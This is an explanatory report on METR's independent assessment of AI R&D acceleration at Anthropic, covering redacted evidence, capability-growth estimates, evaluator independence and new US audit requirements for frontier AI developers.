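METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

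Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, since a training method that speeds up Anthropic could also speed up a less careful company. But a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason and make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave both safety and commercial reasons for limiting what the company publishes, and named computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

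Some of the evidence is public, and it supports a wide range of estimates. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier results might have been understated, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

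A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or that it had almost tripled. METR's judgement that the figure is around two may be better informed than anyone else's outside Anthropic, but readers have to trust it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter, but the uncertainty is also a reason to let more people examine it.

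METR has fewer financial ties to AI companies than most evaluators do. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. It also needs companies to keep giving it access, which could discourage harsh conclusions.

METR's record suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from criticising developers. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access in the following months. A more serious limit is that, as METR acknowledged after a 2025 review, its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

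METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text. METR includes such a statement in each assessment, so readers can see when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. Company red teams publish no equivalent statement.

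The terms have apparently changed since METR began its work in August. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in categories set in advance. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are better, although Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

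In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face also has an interest, because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work. But the November assessment supports her point about repeatable tests, because another evaluator could not repeat METR's work without the same access.

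### The new audit duties

Outside audits may soon become routine. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

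The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to choose their auditors. The companies may choose auditors who depend on them for income, although Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator rule out depending financially or operationally on the company being evaluated, or holding its shares.

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that a new Illinois law is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

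These measures require companies to allow outside examination. They do not specify which systems a red team must attack, how long it must spend on them or which findings it must publish. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline without changing its red team.

Unlike the public, an auditor with access to a red team's internal reports could compare the full list of faults with the published ones, check whether product teams fixed them, and ask whether anyone had looked for misaligned behaviour. Whether auditors do this will depend on the standards they apply and the documents they can see.

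Much will also depend on whether auditors hold companies to a common standard or to each company's own safety framework. Almost none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company to letting third parties search for unfamiliar dangers. An auditor who checked only whether a company had kept its commitments could give a clean report to one that had never allowed such a search.
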